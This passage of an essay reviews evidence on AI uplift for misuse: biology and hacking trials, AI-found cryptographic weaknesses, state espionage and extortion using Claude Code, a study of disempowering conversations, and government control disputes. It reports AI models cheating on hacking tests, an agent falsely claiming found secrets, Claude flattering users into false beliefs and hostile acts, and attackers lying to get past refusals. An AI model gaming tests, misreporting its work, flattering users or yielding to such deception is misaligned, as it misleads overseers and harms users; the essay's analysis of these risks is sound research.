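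Most of the written answers came from ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI, so the study can't show how much people differ. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices probably limited the models' performance.

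The choice of comparison group also affects what a trial can show. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Beam helped them less than Kimi K3 did. This result helps judge whether releasing Beam would make things worse, but it doesn't show how much either model adds to what people could do without AI. If every developer compares its model with a rival's latest, each can truthfully report little extra risk while the total risk keeps rising.

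### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, practical skill is often a bigger obstacle than knowledge, as it was for Aum Shinrikyo. A written test can't show whether AI supplies that skill.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

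Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

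Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). These numbers are too small for a precise comparison. Even if AI tripled the odds of success, a trial this small would fail to detect the effect about a quarter of the time. The AI group did modestly better on other measures. In that group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the group without AI, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

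Even in the group without AI, about one novice in fifteen completed the core tasks in eight weeks, with no teacher. The trial simplified the work and supplied every material, so this doesn't mean that one in fifteen could make a virus at home.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study of the participants' chats and notebooks by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, found that many people in the AI group failed the DNA task because their experiments could not have worked. Many people had taken the trial as proof that hands-on skill was the main barrier. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces of DNA, and 12 of them succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and a few had used the wrong method, so only 29 had set up an experiment that could have worked.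 Of those 29, 41 per cent succeeded, compared with 21 per cent of the original 56.

The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so better advice might not bring everyone up to 41 per cent. Still, a lack of manual skill looks like less of a barrier than it did. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, which would make inexperience a weak safeguard.

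### Why the results differ, and how old they are

Written questions usually come from experts who know what to ask, but a novice in the laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Two in five of Active Site's AI users never showed a model a picture of their work, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. The two findings are hard to compare because persistent people might both ask more and succeed more, and because AISI hasn't published the success rates.

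A laboratory project also fails if any one of its steps fails. If a project has five steps and novices have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each, about 3 per cent of them will finish. If AI raises the chance at every step to 70 per cent, about 17 per cent will finish. But suppose the fifth step is much harder, and novices have only a 5 per cent chance at it. Then only 5 per cent will finish even if AI makes the other four steps certain. An AI that answers most questions very well can therefore add little to a novice's chance of finishing if it doesn't help with the hardest step.

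| Trial | Task in biology | Result | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | Plan an attack | No significant difference | Summer 2023 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solve problems on a computer | About 4 times as accurate with AI | Mid-2025 |
| Hong and colleagues | Complete three laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | August 2025 |
| AISI | Write laboratory instructions | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible result with AI | October 2025 or earlier |
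| Gupta and colleagues | Plan an attack | No material uplift | An unnamed, unreleased model |

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, explained the delay in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. He also notes that this trial tested novices repeating known procedures. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of whether AI helps experts create something new, though experts may be the first people AI makes dangerous.

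### What developers report about newer models

Developers test newer models, including in trials with experts, and publish the results in documents called system cards. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on trials of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists wrote virology protocols. *Section 2*, an online summary of that system card, gives an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and 5.6 with the still earlier Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Biologists made more errors with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, so chance differences between small groups may be nearly as large as the improvement from one generation of models to the next.

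In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had plenty of resources. In September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic based these judgements on many kinds of evidence, and outsiders cannot check them as easily as they could check a trial. But Anthropic is admitting to a danger that it has a commercial reason to play down.

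Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 to the public with strong safeguards, and keeps the less restricted Mythos 5.2 for organisations it has vetted. How much the model adds to an ordinary person's ability therefore depends partly on whether the safeguards hold. By late 2025, AISI had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested. This took an expert ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Safeguards that slow down an expert may well stop most novices, except on models with public weights.

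### Attacks on computers

RAND ran a hacking trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with AI. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical training, but most of the trial's estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance.

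AI helped novices most at the beginning. The researchers think it gave them basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, rather than making them better at every later step. Half of those with AI ran into refusals, and two in five of those refused needed at least three more attempts to get an answer.

Like the biology trials, this one was soon out of date, because its newest models came out in August 2025. AISI also measures how long a hacking task a model can complete alone, based on the time an expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and adds that later models beat the trend. At that pace, the best models of November 2026 would handle tasks about nine times as long as the models available to RAND's participants could. AISI found in 2026 that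 the best models with public weights performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

These measurements have errors in both directions. AISI has caught models cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, which can make them look more capable than they are. *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (MLex, 2026) reports AISI's warning that tests can also understate models' abilities by giving them too little computing power, because models achieve more when they can use more of it.

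If a model can carry out a whole cyberattack alone, the user needs almost no skill, only the intent and a way to get the model to comply. Hacking is therefore the field where AI comes closest to Shear's picture of a tool that supplies all the intelligence. In biology, somebody still has to do the physical work or find a laboratory that will. But even a cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals and power grid would leave most of humanity alive.

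### What the trials say about the chance of success

These trials are evidence about only part of s, the chance in the survival formula that a catastrophic order succeeds. A would-be murderer has to obtain materials, make the weapon, spread it and defeat any defences. Active Site's participants received their materials, and nobody in any trial had to defeat a defence.

The effect of uplift depends on the starting value of s, the chance that a catastrophic order succeeds. If a million controllers together give one such order a year and s is 0.0001, a fivefold increase in s lowers the chance of 50 years without a catastrophe from 99.5 to about 97.5 per cent. If s is 0.01, the same increase lowers it from 61 to 8 per cent. The trials estimate the size of the increase for some stages of the work, but nobody has measured the starting value.

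The trials provide almost no evidence about p, the chance that a person gives such an order, because the volunteers had no wish to hurt anyone. AI could still raise p if it leads people to try something they would otherwise have thought beyond their ability. The motivation that RAND saw among novice hackers is weak evidence of this, since persisting with a puzzle is very different from deciding to kill.

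The trials also tested harms far smaller than extinction. Amazon's participants made plans to cause a hundred casualties, and the laboratory tasks followed procedures that biologists already know. A recipe for ruin would probably be new, and no trial has tested whether a person with AI could find one or use it to kill even isolated groups and people in shelters.

### What forecasters expect

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent when the experts were asked to suppose that AI had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting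 test. It fell back to 0.4 per cent when they also assumed mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and strong safeguards on AI models.

Most of these experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. They then overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. The institute asked 77 people, some of them superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), to predict the result of the Active Site trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median prediction that 27 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median prediction of 40 per cent.

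When the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This question also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, and it included laboratory accidents as well as attacks. If a future trial found that half of novices with AI succeeded instead of one in twenty, the median forecaster would put the risk at 1.3 per cent instead of 0.3. A tenfold rise in laboratory success would raise the forecast risk only about fourfold, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to spread the pathogen.

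Such forecasts deserve limited weight. The median doesn't show how deeply the forecasters disagreed. The middle half of them originally gave answers from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Experience can't soon show who was right either, because a decade without such an outbreak would have a 97 per cent chance if the yearly risk were 0.3 per cent, and still an 86 per cent chance if it were 1.5 per cent. The questions also concern a disaster of 100,000 deaths, and a forecaster who judges that risk well may have no special insight into the risk of a billion deaths, ten thousand times as many.

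In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved, from none to extreme. Seventy-three per cent chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. The same share did so for authoritarian rulers who use AI to control their populations, as PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* also reports. These answers aren't probabilities, because someone can be extremely concerned about an unlikely event, and most AI researchers are not experts on viruses or dictators.

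*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a more recent survey of 272 AI experts, who answered in three rounds in late 2025. They rated 24 risks. Among those they expected to do the most severe harm within five years were dangerous capabilities, which include the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Some of the more worried experts argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. But the estimate also covers countries that could become authoritarian for reasons other than AI, and it is not a forecast of permanent tyranny, since an authoritarian country can become democratic again.

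AI Impacts also asked the researchers it surveyed how likely AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered, and the median answer was 5 per cent. It did not ask whether the AI would be obeying anyone, so we can't tell how much of this risk the researchers attributed to AI that people controlled.

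## What has happened with AI systems already in use

The volunteers in uplift trials had no personal use for what they made. Outside the laboratory, people use AI systems for their own purposes, some of which are hostile. These cases are relevant to the argument about obedient tools when someone directed an AI and it did roughly what that person wanted. Cases in which AI agents acted against their instructions are not evidence for or against the argument, because it assumes that people will overcome such failures of control.

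### Flaws in the mathematics that protects data

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital messages so that recipients can check who sent them. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break most of the signatures now in use. Experts had reviewed it for two years without finding the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model and one researcher found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

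HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether this was possible. Several copies of Mythos Preview read the published research, ran calculations and exchanged messages. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

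The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice about managing the project. Another Anthropic researcher had the same model work on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Cryptographers often study weakened versions of AES to learn how strong the full cipher is. At first the model kept replying that there was nothing easy to find. The researcher sent a few short messages telling it to aim higher, and within about a week it had found an attack on a weakened version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous attack. Two people then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

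This resembles the situation Shear describes, in which a person makes a wish and a tool supplies nearly all the intelligence needed to fulfill it. But the researchers wanted something harmless, and they did not have to act on the result before they understood it.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave the US government and some companies advance copies of the research. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after the announcement.

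Someone hostile who found the attack would have gained nothing immediately, because nobody had deployed HAWK. They could have kept the attack secret and hoped that HAWK would be widely adopted, but they would still have needed a better attack to break its larger versions. The $100,000 cost would have kept out most lone criminals, but not a government or a successful gang.

RSA, an older system that protects much of the internet, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a public number. From 2020 the record for factoring a number published as a challenge stood at 829 bits. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition announced that he had factored an 862-bit challenge number with the help of AI agents. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one with Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, so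 anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run AI. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which means roughly 1,100 processors ran at once. Weis used idle machines, but a hostile person renting the processors at an assumed $2 an hour would have paid about $500,000. The AI replaced much of the skilled labour, but an attacker would still have needed the hardware, and renting so much of it would have attracted some notice.

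The challenge numbers protect nothing, so a hostile group would have attacked real keys. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports Weis's view that many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys, but that ordinary computers still cannot break 2,048-bit keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, made attacks on 1,024-bit keys even cheaper in November. Specialists consider 1,024-bit keys obsolete, so such attacks would mostly harm owners who had neglected to replace them.

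When Anthropic published the attack on HAWK, it asked what researchers should do if a model found flaws in systems that people rely on. Within five months, models had found such flaws. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December three American agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated what they said.

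The companies have not said what these weaknesses would let an attacker do, or at what cost. But someone hostile who found them would have had no reason to tell anyone. Two companies found such weaknesses independently within months, so it is quite plausible that a third party could too, and the joint statement points out that there are laboratories outside the United States. The independent discoveries also suggest that someone hostile couldn't expect to keep the advantage for long.

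Some of the harm would have been permanent. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's communications, says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. New encryption protects future messages but not the copies adversaries already have. Replacing encryption is also slow. In June President Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to new standards, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027. A model can find a flaw in days that institutions need years to repair, which is the mismatch Nielsen fears.

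Outside experts responded quickly when they had the chance. On 16 November, Anthropic gave several independent cryptographers a separate set of results about the lattices that some of the new standards rely on. Two weeks later, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the most prominent new attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best attacks already known. The group advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, but to develop alternatives based on different mathematics in case someone improves the attack.

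Defenders had a head start in all these cases because the companies with the strongest models looked for flaws and reported them. That depended on the companies' choices, and it meant that very few people knew about the flaws. The NSA helps to repair the weaknesses, but it also intercepts foreign communications, so it could be the first to exploit them. None of these flaws is a recipe for ruin, however much economic damage a complete collapse of encryption would do.

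### Spies and extortionists

Some people with hostile aims have already used AI systems successfully. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its agent for programmers. In November it reported that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used the agent to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

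The spies got past the model's refusals by lying about who they were and what the work was for. The agent sometimes claimed to have found secret information that was actually public, or passwords that didn't work, so the spies had to check its results, which slowed them down.

Claude's refusals failed, but Anthropic could monitor the computers Claude ran on, so it traced the operation over about ten days, closed the accounts, and alerted victims and the authorities. Developers cannot monitor a group that runs a model with public weights on its own machines. The best such models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so monitoring by developers mainly restrains people who want the latest abilities.

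In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Some demands exceeded $500,000. This is a small example of a tool replacing the cooperation that a wrongdoer used to need. Such a campaign would once have taken a team, whose members might have quarrelled, talked to the police or refused to attack hospitals.

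OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks that misused its models since February 2024. It found that they mostly used AI to speed up old methods and had not gained new ways to attack. In November 2025, Google described malicious software that queried a language model while running, though some of it was still experimental. Google disabled the accounts and other resources linked to the software.

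The people in these reports wanted secrets, money or political influence, all of which require living victims. This fits the view that malice usually stops short of extinction. But the reports cover only people the companies caught and chose to write about, so they would not include somebody who patiently planned a murder with a public model. A company also has reasons to publicise a threat it stopped and keep quiet about one it missed. Some security specialists complained that Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign gave outsiders too little evidence to check its figures.

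The lack of any known AI-assisted catastrophe is only weakly reassuring. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Even if the yearly risk had been as high as 20 per cent, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would have been 41 per cent. For most of those years, the available systems were also much weaker than current ones, which are themselves weaker than the superhuman tool Shear has in mind.

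### What ordinary users ask for

Most users have no hostile aims, so their conversations better show how well-meaning people behave with a helpful tool. Two Anthropic researchers and two outside colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models classify and summarise the conversations.

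Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that she believes things that aren't true, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. A conversation seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user saying she regretted following Claude's advice.

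| What the conversation may distort | A severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user regularly leaves moral judgements to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

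Even at these low rates, if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs. The risks were concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

Claude misled people mostly by agreeing with them, and seldom by making things up. Users brought a suspicion or a flattering idea about themselves, Claude agreed emphatically, and they built on its answer. Some came to believe that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, and a few ended relationships or confronted the supposed plotters. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, typically with comments such as "it wasn't me".

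That regret is a minor example of what Shear may mean when he says that people's wishes are not stable. The user wanted to send the message, the tool helped her make it as effective as possible, and a moment later she wished she hadn't sent it. Without the tool, she might have given up on the message while looking for the words.

The conversations about conflict resemble the behaviour of a bad ruler even more closely. In one group, users asked for moral verdicts on neighbours, relatives, business opponents and public figures. Claude called people "abusive" or "monsters" and praised confrontational plans with words like "devastating", and users cited its judgements to justify increasingly aggressive actions. The classifier also mistakenly flagged conversations in which users made the AI call them "Master", which Sharma and colleagues suggest could inflate a user's sense of authority.

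Users tended to like these exchanges. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of approving ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell well below average only when there were signs that people had acted or judged against their own values, often because they had already expressed regret. People notice some of the harm, but they are least likely to notice when an AI has misled them about the facts. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery, and the evidence here comes from people with real problems.

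Developers have often used such ratings to train models. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave it several possible answers to each of 360 invented requests, all designed to tempt an AI into taking over the user's judgement. Picking the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. So training with it probably wouldn't have made the problem worse, but wouldn't have fixed it either.

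The share of rated conversations with these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. Their classifier is also rough. It came within one level of human judges more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't see what most users did afterwards. If the advice ruined a friendship and the user never came back to say so, the study would not have counted that harm.

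The study excluded users who showed malicious intent, and it did not directly examine people in power. If its average rate applied to a head of government who had 20 conversations a day with an AI, she could expect five or six conversations a year with a severe risk of distorting her beliefs. A careful leader with good advisers might have none, while a suspicious one who liked agreement might have hundreds. Most users in the study had little power to act on what they came to believe, and someone close to them could often tell them they were wrong.

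### Who decides what a model may do

Several parties want to control the most powerful models, and in 2026 two of them, Anthropic and the US Defense Department, went to court. They had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. It allowed the military to use Claude widely, but its terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the department (now called the Department of War), ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

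Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth told Dario Amodei to accept the new terms within three days, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later his officials ordered its removal within 180 days.

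Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk to national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the company was considering its next step.

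The department had a reasonable case. Voters can remove a government and courts can stop it from breaking the law, whereas Anthropic is an unelected company. An army also has good reason to avoid depending on a supplier that may object to how the army uses its product. But a limit of "any lawful use" prohibits only what the law prohibits, and legislators wrote most surveillance law when governments needed people to read what they collected. If an AI could read everything, a government might watch its whole population without breaking any existing rule.

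Independent institutions did act as checks. A company refused a powerful customer, and judges disagreed about whether the government had gone too far. But these checks were slow. The 180 days allowed for removing Claude ran out about three weeks before the appeals court ruled. The refusal also withheld only one company's model, so the government could still pursue the same use with another. A refusal achieves much less if someone else will take the job, as with the general who would not lead his troops into Beijing.

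Another dispute was over who may use the models at all. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order told security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework for developers to volunteer unreleased models for assessment. A Lawfare analysis published in October notes that the order explicitly says it creates no licensing requirement.

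Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, which forced the company to withdraw both. On 26 June it cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organisations. The same day, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to users whom officials had vetted. According to Stratfor, OpenAI said that such vetting should not become the long-term norm. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July.

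Critics with very different politics objected to how the government did this. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that officials had justified the export controls with verbal evidence and that nobody had reported an expert evaluation. It called the result a licensing system in disguise. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached nearly the same conclusion. It added that the administration had reportedly finished its framework in August but declined to publish it. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release details in November.

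The episode is partly encouraging for people who worry about obedient tools. A government that believed a model was dangerous took it away from the public within days, over the developer's objections. Many people doubt that any state could do this during a commercial race. Shear wants a whole society to guard the most dangerous tools, and something like that is evidently possible, at least for models that run on a company's own computers.

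But a few officials, not the public, guarded these models, under rules that outsiders couldn't read and that first divided users by nationality. Outsiders had no good way to show that the withdrawal was a mistake, if it was one, and no way to learn from it if it prevented an attack. The same powers would let a government keep the strongest models for itself and organisations it favours, in which case measures against a lone murderer would make it easier for a mad king to get the tool.

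Just Security argues that the order is likely to strengthen both the White House and the AI industry. This could weaken the check each provides on the other. When Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms in February, it risked losing a customer. Since June, a company that refuses the government's terms has also had to consider that the government could delay or block its next model.
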